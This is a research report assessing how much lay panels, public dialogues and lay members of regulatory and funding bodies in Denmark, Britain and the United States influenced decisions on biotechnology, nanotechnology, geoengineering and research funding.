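The survey may still understate the effect, because members' impressions are a poor way to detect influence that takes years. The health information Act passed in 1996, after the idea behind it had gone through a motion, three bills, a hearing and an expert committee. A member who voted for it had no particular reason to remember a conference in 1989.

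Heierbacher also notes that the Board had more support from the left than from the right, which fits the 1991 vote. The Board had to keep reminding members that it existed, and Parliament seldom asked it to study anything. Members did come to use the hearings that the Board organised for parliamentary committees from 1995. These lasted half a day or a day, were arranged at one or two months' notice, and had experts answer the questions. They took place when a committee needed them, whereas the reports of lay panels often did not arrive in time.

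### How freely the panels judged

If a panel only repeats what its experts tell it, consulting the experts directly would be cheaper. *Experts on public trial* (Blok, 2007) is the best study of whether panels do this, though it covers a conference outside biotechnology. The conference, held in May 2003, was on environmental economics, which estimates the costs and benefits of environmental policy in money. Blok attended the public sessions, analysed the documents and interviewed the Board's project coordinator. He had no access to the panel's private discussions, so he had to infer from its report which experts had persuaded it.

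The subject was already partisan. The right-of-centre government elected in 2001 had promised "more environment for money", cut environmental spending and set up an institute for cost-benefit analysis under Bjørn Lomborg, a statistician whom environmentalists regarded as an opponent. To avoid a shouting match over the method, the Board asked the panel to examine its strengths and weaknesses. The background material began with the assumption that environmental economics would grow more influential. Blok does not accuse the Board of bias, but he thinks this framing made outright rejection look naive and helps to explain why the panel's answer was "yes, but". The panel accepted the method as a practical tool "provided certain fundamental conditions are fulfilled".

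The choice of experts also mattered. Panellists picked them from a list that a planning committee had drawn up. Of the 19 who appeared, nine had trained as economists, and seven of those specialised in the environment. None called themselves an ecological economist, although Denmark had several economists of that school, which is critical of the mainstream. The rest included natural scientists, political scientists, a politician, an environmental sociologist, a member of the Council of Ethics and a representative of a conservation group.

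The sociologist had the most visible effect. She had worked with the surveys that economists use to put a price on nature, so the economists could not dismiss her as an outsider. The panel's report repeated, almost word for word, her points about ethics and about people answering such surveys as consumers when they might judge differently as citizens. She also suggested setting the discount rate at zero. The discount rate is the percentage by which economists mark down future costs and benefits, and at zero a flood in a hundred years counts as much as one tomorrow. The economists had to argue with her in public, which revealed how little they agreed with one another about the right rate, and the panel included that disagreement in its report.

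The panel borrowed wording from one skilled witness, which can fairly be read as a sign of dependence. But it had heard 19 people, most of whom did not share her view, and it sided with her against the largest group in the room and the direction of government policy. It also made its own demands, including that analysts state their uncertainties publicly and that other disciplines help review economists' work, though it did not ask for lay people to join that review. The coordinator told Blok that panellists lost some respect for the economists because the economists did not seem to listen, and some economists made the same complaint about the panel.

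Blok concludes that these events work best as "expert dissent conferences". Lay people cannot check the experts' calculations, but they can judge between specialists who contradict each other in front of them. If that is right, how freely a panel can judge depends on how varied its witnesses are, and the panel is weakest on points where the experts agree.

The 1995 gene therapy panel met this problem when experts, citing Danish patent practice, told it that patents could not cover medical treatments. This was true of methods of treatment, but a company could still seek a patent on a gene, or on the virus that carries it into a patient's cells, and the holder of such a patent can control who offers a therapy and at what price. Although the Board's introduction had listed cost among the open questions, a panel that took the experts' answer at face value would have had little reason to connect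 cost with patents, and no dissenting witness seems to have pointed out the connection. The 1999 food panel shows that lay people could handle the subject once it was open for discussion. It wrote its own question about patents and monopolies, heard from a company's head of patents, and proposed the five-year limit.

The 2003 report had no effect in Parliament. The parliamentary group on environmental policy did not discuss it, which the coordinator called untypical and disappointing. Blok attributes this to the government's existing commitment to the method. In 1991 the government had also already taken a position, on a different question and opposed to the panel's, but an opposition majority was ready to take up the panel's cause.

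### The end of the public Board

The Danish government dissolved the Board in 2011. Participedia gives no reason for the decision, but the Board's weak position in Parliament probably contributed. The Board depended on public funding, few members of Parliament credited its best-known method with results, and the parties that liked it least had governed for most of the previous decade.

The Board reopened in 2012 as the Danish Board of Technology Foundation, a private organisation that still uses consensus conferences. Much of its best-known work is now international. With public and private partners it developed World Wide Views, in which citizens in many places consider the same topic, and it has used the method for global warming, energy and biodiversity (Participedia's *The Danish Board of Technology Foundation* (2010)). Danish panels can still question experts and write reports, but the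 public body that Parliament created to bring those reports to its members no longer exists.

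## UK public dialogues and what the research councils funded

Britain's research councils commissioned their own dialogues and also decided which research to fund, so the public's advice went directly to the bodies that could act on it. The Danish panels, by contrast, advised a Parliament that seldom asked for their help. The councils also consulted the public while synthetic biology was still a small field, as Wilsdon and others had wanted after the dispute over GM crops. A 2008 dialogue on nanotechnology probably changed which topics a £15 million call for proposals covered. The larger dialogue on synthetic biology in 2009 and 2010 changed some of the councils' procedures, but there is no evidence that it moved money from one line of research to another.

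### What the public asked for

TNS-BMRB used its 41 preliminary interviews to prepare the synthetic biology workshops. Nine interviewees were scientists or engineers, seven were social scientists or ethicists, six came from campaigning groups, five from government and regulators, five from industry and insurance, four from consumer groups, three from research funders and two from religious bodies. They disagreed about the value of the exercise. A regulator thought it useful to talk before the press became excited. A social scientist feared that it would raise false hopes or needless fears while there were no products to discuss, and the funders thought the conversation would be simpler in ten years.

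The 160 workshop participants gave synthetic biology conditional support. They found it exciting and frightening, but did not call for a moratorium. Their support depended largely on whether the organisms would be contained. They were fairly comfortable with microbes that make drugs or turn farm waste into fuel inside a closed plant, but far less comfortable with releasing microbes to clean up pollution. They also worried that companies would patent new crops and create monopolies.

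Participants cared as much about how scientists work as about products. Researchers had filmed short diaries of their working lives, and participants noticed how many of the researchers were on short contracts. They reasoned that people who must keep publishing to stay employed might overlook risks or play down bad results. They wanted every synthetic biologist to answer five questions: what the work is for, why they want to do it, what they stand to gain, what else it might do, and how they know they are right.

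Participants wanted larger changes from the funders. The councils judged the technical merit of grant applications in one committee and their ethics in another, and participants thought this taught scientists that the consequences were someone else's job. They wanted a single panel to weigh both, some form of lay review, and a broader idea of good science. According to TNS-BMRB, they were not asking for a lay seat at the two-day meeting that ranks applications, because such a technical meeting tends to shut lay people out of the discussion. They partly agreed with Wolpert, who had dismissed lay seats as tokenism, though they started from the opposite position.

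### What the councils promised and what they did

Douglas Kell and David Delpy, the chief executives of BBSRC and EPSRC respectively, responded in a joint letter dated 2 November 2010, although the evaluators place it in October. BBSRC and EPSRC (2010) set out a list of actions, and in 2013 the councils published their own account of the results, *Synthetic Biology Dialogue – Impacts*.

| What the chief executives said they would do | What had happened by 2013 |
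|---|---|
| Publish a short summary and take the findings to Parliament | Both happened, the second at a meeting in December 2010 |
| Raise the public's worries about regulation with government | Delpy exchanged letters with the government's chief scientific adviser; the councils report no change in the rules |
| Hold a workshop for researchers, members of the public and others | A workshop took place in Bristol in February 2011, with an invited audience from the funded research networks and centre |
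| Support ethics training for researchers | BBSRC set up a course that uses the five questions; the councils were jointly developing another |
| Review how they monitor ethical and social issues | BBSRC began asking all applicants to consider these issues when they apply, not later |
| Explore public input into what applicants must show | BBSRC explored it and decided that it was not practical at the time |
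| Commission work on judging new technologies early | The work began in 2011 and fed EPSRC's policy on responsible innovation |
| Look into citizens' panels before committing funds | The councils report no such panel |
| Review past dialogues | The review appeared in July 2012 |

The item about citizens' panels mattered most for research direction because it would have involved lay people in funding decisions before they were made. The chief executives had said only that they would look into ways of using more public input, and gave panels as one example. The 2013 account goes through the letter heading by heading and does not mention panels. It cites other dialogues instead, one on bioenergy and one on a BBSRC strategic priority. The councils wrote the account to show the dialogue's influence, so they are unlikely to have left out a panel that had met. A stakeholder had told Grant and Gardiner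 that involving the public was "one of the hardest things we've committed to".

The researchers at the Bristol workshop were polite but not very enthusiastic. Of the 24 who answered a survey afterwards, 14 said the recommendations would affect them a little, six a lot and three not at all. Some pointed out that they already had to describe possible applications to win a grant. They also raised a good objection to the five questions, that scientists will exaggerate if funders press them to explain why their work matters. One respondent wrote that social scientists were "hijacking this process".

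The clearest effect of the dialogue was that BBSRC moved the ethics question to the start of its application process, after participants complained that applicants could leave ethics to others. Grant and Gardiner describe the review behind this change as a direct result of the dialogue, though BBSRC says it also drew on earlier ones. A joint call worth up to £2.4 million also asked applicants how they would address social and ethical concerns. The dialogue therefore counts as having "shaped the terms", in a small way. The councils do not name any application that failed or changed because of the answers, and participants had hoped to get away from box-filling. One expert who took part told the evaluators that much of a dialogue's value was "the political value of being able to say we did one".

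### Whether any money moved

The councils had committed to synthetic biology before the public met, setting up seven research networks and a centre at Imperial College London. Grant and Gardiner cite an estimate that total British funding for the field from 2005 to 2010 was between £18 million and £33 million.

Much larger sums followed. In 2011 BBSRC invited bids for its largest grants and named synthetic biology as a priority. Six projects won about £20 million, according to *Strategy and funding for Synthetic Biology*, a presentation from about 2013 by Boyce, a BBSRC manager. George Osborne, the chancellor, announced the award on 9 November 2012 (*UK Science gets a cash injection*, 2012), so the "2011 round" and the "£20 million boost" of 2012 are the same money. Boyce put funding at about £95 million by 2013.

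The six projects concerned low-carbon fuel, agrochemicals, new strains of useful microbes, biomethane, industrial catalysts and a cereal that needs less fertiliser. In their 2013 account, the councils name no topic that they added or dropped because of the dialogue. The list fits the public's preferences quite well, since most of the projects use microbes as factories and none would release microbes to clean up pollution, although the cereal belongs to the group of uses that worried participants. But BBSRC would probably have chosen a similar list anyway, because its job is to fund industrial and agricultural bioscience, and microbes were the organisms that synthetic biologists knew how to engineer.

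The dialogue had no traceable effect on either the amount of funding or the choice of topics. It may have influenced the total, since one participant had called £33 million out of £2,900 million "peanuts", and TNS-BMRB reported a view that the field deserved more money if its promise was genuine. But ministers had a strong reason of their own to fund the field, which was economic growth. In 2013 the government named synthetic biology as one of "eight great technologies", alongside satellites, robotics and energy storage. David Willetts, the science minister, announced the main programme that July, including £20 million for research centres, £18 million for making DNA and £10 million for start-up companies. UKRI, the body that now contains the research councils, puts the whole programme at £102 million, while delegates at Willetts's speech tweeted a total of £126 million.

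The councils also had a defensive reason for consulting the public. Marris, a social scientist, quotes a warning in a 2009 EPSRC document that public fears "may obstruct research in this field", as they had with GM. This supports the sceptics' view of why funders hold dialogues, but it does not prove that EPSRC ignored what the public said.

### The public's place in the Roadmap

The programme that Willetts announced followed the *Synthetic Biology Roadmap for the UK*, which a government-appointed group published in July 2012. In their 2013 account, the councils say that the dialogue influenced the group's broad make-up and the topics it covered. Two of the group's members, Marris and Calvert, give a different account in *Science and Technology Studies in Policy* (2020).

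The group first met in November 2011 under a chairman from Shell. Its members came from large companies, the research councils, the government's trade body and synthetic biology laboratories. In February 2012, after four meetings, it recruited Jane Calvert, a social scientist, because nobody was covering ethical, social and legal questions. Marris joined at the same time. No member came from a group critical of the field. If the dialogue had shaped the membership, the social scientists would probably have been there from the start.

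Marris and Calvert found that the rest of the group saw the public mainly as an obstacle. An early draft of the group's vision wanted the field to be "widely publicly supported". They persuaded the group to change this to "of clear public benefit", so that the scientists would have to show a benefit. Marris and Calvert also renamed a chapter called "acceptability" as "responsible research and innovation" and wrote about half of it. They used the dialogue to argue that people wanted to discuss the purpose of the research as well as its risks.

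Other people then edited the chapter, adding a heading on "public acceptability" and a box that described the dialogue mainly in terms of whether participants had supported the research. The summary reduced responsible innovation to "awareness, training and adherence to prevailing regulatory frameworks". Marris and Calvert do not think anyone did this on purpose. Tight deadlines left most members no chance to read the final text, and the editors seem to have rewritten an unfamiliar idea in familiar terms.

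They are describing their own disappointment, and a civil servant on the group was more positive, saying in 2012 that working with social scientists had made a real difference to how his department thought. Even so, their account matches what Smallman found when she compared public dialogues with government documents. It adds that the public's questions about purpose reached the drafting stage, where editors turned them into questions about risk and support.

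### Responsible innovation and the balloon that never flew

Responsible innovation means asking, while research is still under way, what it might lead to and whom it would serve, and changing course if the answers require it. In October 2013 EPSRC adopted a framework with four parts: anticipate, reflect, engage and act. The public dialogue was one of several influences on it.

In 2011 EPSRC and the Economic and Social Research Council paid Richard Owen and Phil Macnaghten to work out how funders could judge emerging technologies earlier. Macnaghten is the most visible link between the resulting framework and the dialogue, because TNS-BMRB thanked him for contributing to the dialogue. The framework's acknowledgements also cite the page of the Roadmap that Marris and Calvert wrote, which drew on the dialogue. These links connect the dialogue to the framework, but Macnaghten was an expert who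 had studied public concerns about technology for years, and EPSRC's work was already under way.

The other major influence was a dispute over SPICE, a research project on whether particles sprayed into the upper atmosphere could cool the Earth. Its researchers planned an outdoor engineering test that would spray a small amount of water from a balloon tethered about a kilometre up. The councils that funded SPICE made the test conditional on a review by a panel, which Macnaghten chaired. In June 2011 the panel assessed the researchers on five criteria. It was satisfied with the test's safety and its compliance with regulations, but wanted the team to do more work on explaining the project, thinking through its later uses, and finding out what the public and other interested groups thought.

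EPSRC postponed the test that September. In May 2012 the researchers called it off, citing a patent application connected with the project and the lack of rules for this kind of research. The indoor work continued. Jack Stilgoe, Owen and Macnaghten used SPICE as the worked example in a 2013 article, and EPSRC based its framework on that article.

The panel was responsible for at least the delay. Campaign groups were demanding cancellation by the time EPSRC acted, but the panel had already withheld its approval. The panel's members were specialists, however, so the case is not evidence that lay members have power. Lay people might well have allowed the balloon test. In public workshops run by Cardiff University researchers, most participants were willing to let the engineering test go ahead, although few were comfortable with cooling the planet this way. An earlier dialogue by the environmental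 research council also found conditional support for such research.

The councils eventually made responsible innovation a condition of funding, writing it into their agreement with a synthetic biology centre at the University of Bristol, one of six such centres. In *Embedding Responsible Innovation within Synthetic Biology research and innovation* (2020), Pansera, Owen and colleagues report on the centre from 2014 to 2019. They found inventive efforts to get scientists to reflect and to involve outsiders, but the centre struggled to show that these had changed how scientists routinely worked. Owen helped devise the approach and had reason to report success, which makes the finding more credible. The University of Cambridge's engineering biology centre still lists the five questions on its website.

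### The nanotechnology call of 2008

EPSRC had already run a narrower dialogue with a much clearer result. It planned to fund research on nanotechnology for healthcare, but had money for only one or two of the many possible uses. Before writing the call for proposals, it consulted researchers, industry, doctors and the public. The workshops considered six possible uses, according to *Connecting public dialogue with policy in nanomedicine* (Soft Machines, 2008) by the physicist Richard Jones, who advised EPSRC and sat on the dialogue's steering committee.

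The participants strongly supported the research as a whole, and some thought that too much caution would make the field stagnate. They preferred technologies that would give people more control over their own health. They put early diagnosis and prevention first and better-targeted drugs for serious diseases second. They had the most misgivings about "theranostics", devices inside the body that would both diagnose a problem and treat it automatically. They disliked giving a device that much control. They were also lukewarm about using nanotechnology to discover drugs, because they thought drug companies would get the benefit.

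In June 2008 EPSRC announced its call, which covered the two uses that the public had ranked highest. *Nanotech research funding halted by a thumbs-down from the public* (Corbyn 2008) reported this as probably the first case of its kind. Blackwell, EPSRC's senior manager for nanotechnology, objected to the headline, replying that the council still accepted proposals in every area and had considered the public's views alongside advice from researchers and users. But he confirmed that the public's views had contributed to the choice of topics, and said that EPSRC would tell applicants and reviewers about the participants' concerns.

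The case meets two of the four tests, since there is a recorded decision, made after the workshops, that matched their ranking. The other two are harder to apply, because EPSRC had no existing plan to fund theranostics and the other groups it consulted may have preferred the same two topics. Jones said that the public had given EPSRC something to think about "which was not obvious", but also that scientists had been "really excited" by theranostics. If they were, it would have been a serious contender without the public. The verdict is "changed the decision", but only for a single call, and it rests partly on the word of Jones, who had helped to run the dialogue. Stilgoe, then at Demos, said at the time that the real test would be whether the funded projects looked any different.

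### Three dialogues with less to show

The fertility regulator, most of whose members are lay people, told ministers in March 2013 that its consultation had found broad support for mitochondrial donation. Parliament approved the technique in February 2015, with the Commons voting for it by 382 to 128. The consultation had no traceable effect on the decision or its terms, although it is often cited as a successful dialogue. Parliament had already given ministers the power to permit such treatment by regulation in 2008, and in 2012 the Nuffield Council on Bioethics, an independent expert body, had judged it ethical if it proved safe enough. The best candidate for a condition that the public shaped is the rule that children cannot learn the identity of the woman who donated the mitochondria, but the Nuffield Council had already advised against requiring donors to be identifiable. The dialogue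 may well have made members of Parliament more confident about voting yes, which would have been valuable to ministers.

The John Innes Centre, a plant and microbial research institute in Norwich, held a dialogue in 2015 on its science strategy for 2017 to 2022, with BBSRC sharing the cost. Seventeen people met in Norwich and 15 in Birmingham, each group for an evening and most of the next day, and another 446 joined an online discussion. In one exercise, participants distributed dots representing funding among a set of the institute's projects. Rowe and Watermeyer (2016) evaluated the dialogue in *John Innes Centre engagement on its proposed Science Strategy 2017-2022* and found perhaps the highest satisfaction they had measured at such an event. Between half and two-thirds of the workshop participants expected to influence the strategy. But the evaluators reported in March 2016, before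 the strategy took effect, and concluded that it was too early to judge the dialogue's influence, so the verdict is "no traceable effect".

The participants also said that the material they received had influenced them strongly, and they most enjoyed learning about the institute's work. The influence is understandable, since they came knowing little about plant science. But the institute supplied both the projects and the scientists who explained them, whereas a Danish panel heard witnesses who contradicted one another.

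*GM food.* In 2009 the Labour government asked the Food Standards Agency to run a dialogue on genetically modified food, with a budget of about £500,000. It broke down before the public had taken part. Two members of its steering group, Helen Wallace of the campaign group GeneWatch and the vice-chair, Brian Wynne, resigned within days of each other in late spring 2010. Wynne was the sociologist who had argued that governments treat the public as a threat. Both thought the agency was biased in favour of GM. Willetts, newly in office, stopped the project that September.

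The synthetic biology dialogue, which finished in the same year, had a similar weakness. Grant and Williams reported that its oversight group had inherited its principles from the steering group and needed longer to build trust, and that management "did not always run smoothly", but the group's members stayed. Synthetic biology had no products on sale and no history of protest, so campaigners risked less by taking part.

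### Why some dialogues reached a decision

| Case | The decision that was waiting | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Nanotechnology for healthcare, 2008 | Which one or two of six topics to fund | Changed the decision, for one call |
| Synthetic biology, 2009–10 | None on research topics | Shaped the terms of BBSRC's applications; no traceable effect on topics or money |
| GM food, 2010 | None; the project collapsed | No traceable effect |
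| SPICE review, 2011 | Whether a balloon test could go ahead | Changed the decision, but the panel was made up of specialists |
| Mitochondrial donation, 2012–13 | Whether to use an existing legal power | No traceable effect |
| John Innes Centre, 2015 | A five-year science strategy | No traceable effect |

Doubleday and Teubner carried out the review that the chief executives had promised, published as *Public Dialogue Review* (2012). They examined 14 dialogues and consultations by the research councils, concentrating on the six with formal evaluations, and concluded that the choice of method mattered less than the organisation that commissioned the work. Successful dialogues had careful planning, visible support from senior managers, decision-makers who attended in person, suitable oversight, and staff able to learn from the results. They considered the synthetic biology dialogue particularly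 successful because both councils had senior advisory panels on societal issues that could act on what they heard.

The synthetic biology dialogue met most of these conditions, which explains why it changed procedures but not why it left the research topics unchanged. Doubleday and Teubner counted a dialogue as successful if it contributed to the councils' strategy and practice, a looser standard than changing a decision. The research councils had commissioned both the dialogues and the review, so they were in effect reviewing themselves.

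Their other main finding was that participants said much the same things whatever the subject. They gave conditional support, wanted benefits and risks shared fairly, thought that society rather than business should set the agenda for public research, distrusted high-tech solutions to complicated social problems, and wanted regulators to start thinking early. In a separate study of 17 British dialogues, Macnaghten and Jason Chilvers also found recurring concerns about the purposes of research, trust in institutions, the speed of change and people's sense of powerlessness. If the answers are this predictable, another general dialogue gives a funder little new information about which project to choose. The nanotechnology workshops produced a ranking of six particular options, which nobody could have worked out from the earlier reports.

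Grant and Gardiner suggest the opposite for synthetic biology: that the dialogue's findings had more influence because they were general, since the five questions could apply to any research the councils funded. That seems right for training courses and application forms, but it is much less convincing for the choice of topics, because a question that applies equally to every project does not help choose between them.

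The sponsor's power to act on the results also mattered. EPSRC both commissioned the nanotechnology workshops and wrote the call, and choosing two popular topics over a third that scientists also liked did it no harm. The research councils commissioned the synthetic biology dialogue too, but by 2012 ministers and an industry-led group were making the larger choices, and they wanted growth. Jones makes a similar point in Soft Machines' *Public Engagement and Nanotechnology*, stressing the choice of subject and the sponsor's commitment and ability to use the result. These conditions may not be enough. The John Innes Centre was planning its own strategy and asked people to rank particular projects, yet no changed decision is on record.

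The hope that early dialogue would work better therefore needs qualifying. Marris and Calvert describe what David Collingridge in 1980 called the dilemma of control. While a technology is new, people can still influence it but cannot tell how it will develop, and by the time they can tell, it is hard to influence. Synthetic biology was at the first stage in 2009, and participants could only ask good questions. The nanotechnology workshops were also held early, but a decision was only months away and its options had been set out.

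Sciencewise now seems to have accepted this, since Weeks insists on a link to a policy decision. The nanotechnology dialogue would easily meet that requirement, but the synthetic biology dialogue might not, because it informed no particular review or law. But participants in a dialogue tied to a pending decision have to take that decision's options largely as given. Experts drew up the six nanotechnology topics, and the John Innes Centre chose which of its projects the public would rank. Lay people did not write the questions in either case, whereas a Danish panel did.

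## Bodies in which lay members had a vote

Danish panellists and British workshop participants gave advice, but politicians or officials made the decisions. Some other bodies have given people from outside science a vote. If formal power determines how much lay members achieve, these bodies should have achieved more. If Wolpert was right about public ignorance, they should have made worse technical judgements.

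A board in Cambridge, Massachusetts, had the clearest effect on the rules for research, although its members' vote was formally only advisory. Britain's fertility regulator has far more power, but its lay and professional members decide together, so it is hard to tell what the lay majority contributes.

| Body | Seats for people other than scientists | What a vote could do | Verdict on their effect |
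|---|---|---|---|
| Cambridge Experimentation Review Board, 1976–77 | Nearly all | Advise the health commissioner; the city council then legislated | Shaped the terms |
| Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee, from the late 1970s | Several | Recommend rules and approvals to NIH | No traceable effect |
| Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority | More than half, by law | Set policy; grant or refuse licences | No traceable effect |
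| US Defense Department breast cancer panels, from 1995 | Two on each panel | Score grant applications | No traceable effect |
| Patient-Centered Outcomes Research Institute panels, from 2012 | About half of each panel | Score grant applications | Changed the decision on some grants, number unknown |

### The Cambridge board

In the 1970s biologists learned to join DNA from different species and copy the result inside bacteria. Some scientists feared that a modified microbe might escape and cause disease. On 23 June 1976 NIH released guidelines for this recombinant DNA research. The guidelines graded laboratories from P1 to P4 by physical containment, and bacteria by how thoroughly scientists had weakened them so that they would die outside the laboratory.

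Harvard was planning a special facility for the work, and the Cambridge City Council held its first hearing on the plan that same day. At a second hearing, on 7 July, the council voted 5–4 for a three-month "good faith" moratorium on experiments that required P3 or P4 containment, according to Science for the People's *Current Opinion*. It also voted to set up a review board.

The city manager, James Sullivan, explained his choice of members in a memo to the council (City of Cambridge (1976)). Some people had urged him to seat supporters, opponents and a few neutral citizens. He refused because he expected the two camps to spend their time trying to win over the neutrals. Others wanted a panel of biologists and geneticists, but it was the scientists who disagreed about the hazards, and Sullivan doubted he could find any without a settled view. He therefore appointed residents "from different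 walks of life", among them a former mayor, a structural engineer, a public health nurse and a nun who worked at a local hospital. The board was mostly lay, but one member was a doctor certified in infectious diseases, and the city's health commissioner was to chair the meetings. Cambridge Day counts seven residents and notes that none had done biological research.

The board's formal task was to advise the health commissioner. Sullivan asked it whether research at the P3 level might harm public health in the city. The board could hire consultants with his approval, request reports from the safety committees at Harvard and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), and see plans for new laboratories.

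The members met twice a week for four months and ran the proceedings like a jury trial, with each side presenting its case. The Harvard Crimson's *Testing 'God's Law'* reports 75 hours of testimony from at least 35 people and 25 hours of deliberation. In December 1976 the board decided unanimously that the research could go ahead under rules slightly stricter than NIH's.

The council turned the advice into law on 7 February 1977. Councillors considered 17 amendments to the draft and passed all but three of them, as Dalton reports in *City Council Approves DNA Research*, then adopted the ordinance by nine votes to none. Even Alfred Vellucci, the mayor who had led the opposition to Harvard's plans, voted for it. The City of Cambridge's *Ordinance for the Use of Recombinant DNA Molecule Technology* (1977) cites the board's report by section and adds its conditions to the federal guidelines:

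- Each institution had to write a safety manual, submit it to the city and train all laboratory staff.
- Each institution's safety committee had to include a technician and at least one community representative with no tie to the institution, whom a city health board would approve.
- Every P3 experiment had to use specially weakened bacteria, of a grade called EK2 or higher.
- Laboratories had to check that their bacterial strains were pure and test the modified organisms for resistance to common antibiotics.
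- Institutions had to try to detect whether the bacteria were surviving in their workers, for example in the gut, and to report unusual illnesses to the health commissioner.

The ordinance also banned any experiment that needed more than P3 and EK2 containment, set a fine of $200 a day and allowed the commissioner to close a laboratory that broke the rules. A new Cambridge Biohazards Committee would inspect laboratories and review every proposal. If NIH later lowered the containment level required for an experiment, researchers in Cambridge would still need the committee's approval to use the lower level.

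The board shaped the terms of the research. The evidence for its influence is stronger than for any of the American, Danish or British advice already described, because the council copied the conditions in the mostly lay board's report into law. The board probably did not decide whether the research would happen. The moratorium was temporary and had passed by a single vote, so the work might well have resumed without the board.

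The Cambridge board was only advisory, but it had a large effect because the council had asked for its advice, could legislate at once and had already halted the work. The Roswell Park board had counted delay as a harm, but in Cambridge scientists were already waiting because of the moratorium, and they needed the board's verdict more than the board needed their goodwill. However, the universities had agreed to wait, and they could accept the board's answer. Its influence might have been very different if it had recommended a permanent ban.

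The council revived the board in November 1980 to look at commercial manufacture using recombinant DNA (McKibben, *City Committee Will Study Manufacture Using DNA*, 1980). The permanent committee still exists as the Cambridge Biosafety Committee under the City of Cambridge's *Recombinant DNA Ordinance* (2022). Its members are the health commissioner, a member of the health policy board and at least three people appointed by the city manager. The 1977 ordinance guaranteed a community seat on each university's committee but no lay seat on the city's own.

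### Non-scientists on a national committee

NIH set up the Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee in October 1974 in response to public concern about safety, according to NIH's *About Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee (RAC)*. In the late 1970s the health secretary, Joseph Califano, ordered NIH to add several non-scientists. One of them, Ray Thornton, became its chairman, though he was not a typical layman because he had made policy as a congressman. The National Library of Medicine records that several scientists protested because they feared that laymen would not understand the science. One was Paul Berg, who had organised the 1975 conference at Asilomar in California, where biologists debated whether recombinant DNA research was safe.

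The committee's most important later work was on gene therapy. A presidential commission on medical ethics recommended that the committee review this research, and in April 1983 the committee agreed. A working group then drafted a list of questions for anyone proposing to treat patients with genetic changes that their children would not inherit. The committee adopted the list in 1986, and Hanna calls it the key document in public oversight of the technology. In 1989 LeRoy Walters, who chaired the committee's gene therapy group, told a congressional advisory committee that NIH and the Food and Drug Administration already agreed on gene therapy policy, that seventeen reports on the subject existed, and that genetic testing needed more attention.

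The committee therefore influenced the terms on which gene therapy began, and the non-scientists did not cause the confusion Berg had feared. But they had no traceable effect of their own. The idea of reviewing gene therapy came from the commission, a working group wrote the questions, and Hanna's history mentions no vote that divided scientists from non-scientists. She presents the committee as proof that scientists can proceed cautiously, which suggests that she did not credit the new members with that caution. Their votes were also legally advisory, since NIH made the final decisions.

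### A regulator with a lay majority

Britain's Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority (HFEA) licenses fertility clinics and research on human embryos. It has the binding power that the Cambridge board lacked, because creating or keeping an embryo without a licence is a criminal offence.

The *Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act 1990* bars three groups from being chair or deputy chair of the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority: people who are or have been doctors, people who have worked with eggs, sperm or embryos outside the body, and people who have directly funded or commissioned such research. Of the remaining members, at least a third but fewer than half must come from these groups. With 14 members, for example, the chair and deputy would be lay, and four or five of the other 12 would be professionals, leaving a lay majority of nine or ten. The rule guarantees professionals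 seats but keeps them in the minority. The law for a sister body, the Human Tissue Authority, requires only that at least half of the members have no professional interest in its work.

"Lay" members here can include people with relevant expertise. Under HFEA's *Standing orders* (2026), a moral philosopher, a family lawyer or the head of a patients' group would count as lay, provided they had never practised medicine or worked in the field. Ministers appoint the members rather than drawing them at random, so the lay majority are people the government thinks suitable.

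Besides voting, lay members have some control over procedure. The chair, who must be lay, approves the agenda and appoints members to committees. A third of the members can request an extra meeting in writing. Ordinary meetings, usually at least six a year, are open to the public except for a private session on legal or commercially sensitive matters, whereas the Roswell Park board met in private. The Authority delegates licensing to committees, so its full membership does not vote on every clinic or research project.

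None of this shows whether a lay majority decides differently from a professional one. Evidence of a difference would be a case in which lay members outvoted the professionals to approve a licence or policy. The rules allow this, but do not show that it has happened. On mitochondrial donation, the Authority only advised and Parliament decided.

The arrangement answers part of Wolpert's objection that people without a mandate should not settle moral questions. The UK Parliament settled the largest of these questions itself by forbidding anyone to keep an embryo beyond 14 days, and the Authority cannot vote to extend that limit. The lay members work within limits set by elected politicians and are appointed for no more than three years at a time.

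### Lay scores for research grants

Funding panels provide better evidence about lay members than regulators do, because every panel member scores each application and researchers can compare the scores. The lay members are usually patients or advocates, so strictly they are stakeholders. Studies often call them "consumers".

The US Defense Department's breast cancer programme, which Congress funds, put breast cancer survivors, whom it calls consumers, on its scientific panels in 1995. *Consumer Inclusion in Breast Cancer Scientific Peer Review Panels*, a poster from CDMRP, the office that runs the programme, describes the arrangement. A breast cancer organisation had to nominate each consumer. Staff ranked the applicants, then assigned each panel one newcomer and one mentor who had served before. The consumers reviewed the same detailed proposals as the scientists, mostly for laboratory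 research. The National Academies found that the programme, unusually, also included consumers in the second stage of review, where a panel weighs the applications against the programme's overall aims.

From 1995 to 1997 the programme gave reviewers questionnaires before and after their panels met, and matched the answers of 202 consumers and 1,182 scientists. Similar proportions of the two groups reported being influenced by an application's scientific merit and its other main features. Both groups were more in favour of including consumers after the panels than before. These results are evidence about opinions, and they come from people who ran the programme and had reason to want it to succeed. They do not show whether the consumers' scores changed any funding decisions.

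The Patient-Centered Outcomes Research Institute (PCORI), a US funder of research that compares treatments, offers better data. Fleurence, Forsythe and colleagues (2014), in *Engaging patients and stakeholders in research proposal review*, studied its first round, in November 2012, which drew 480 applications. The systematic review *Peer review of health research funding proposals* sets out the steps:

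1. Three scientists scored each application online, without discussion, and the best third, 152 applications, went forward.
2. Two new scientists, a patient and a stakeholder such as a nurse or doctor scored each of these. They could see the earlier scores and comments. The patient and the stakeholder based their overall score on only three of PCORI's eight criteria, which covered the likely improvement to care and the role of patients in the study.
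3. The best two-thirds, 98 applications, went to a face-to-face meeting, where a panel of 21 people discussed and scored them.
4. PCORI funded the 25 with the best average scores, for a total of $40.7 million.

The scientists' scores agreed little with those of the patients and stakeholders before the meeting, but the panel agreed much more closely afterwards. Of the 25 winning applications, 13 had been among the scientists' top 25 at the first step, so a process with only scientists might have rejected the other 12.

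The 12 changed grants should not all be credited to patients, because the second step also introduced new scientists and the third introduced discussion, which changes results whoever is in the room. In another organisation's reviews, also covered by the systematic review, between 10 and 13 per cent of proposals crossed a notional funding line in either direction after the panel talked. In PCORI's round, 12 applications rose into the top 25 and 12 fell out, so 24 of the 152 that reached the second step crossed the line, or 16 per cent. The two figures are not strictly comparable, and some of the other organisation's panels also included consumers. But if ordinary discussion can move 10 to 13 per cent of proposals, patients and stakeholders may account for only a few of PCORI's 12 changed grants.

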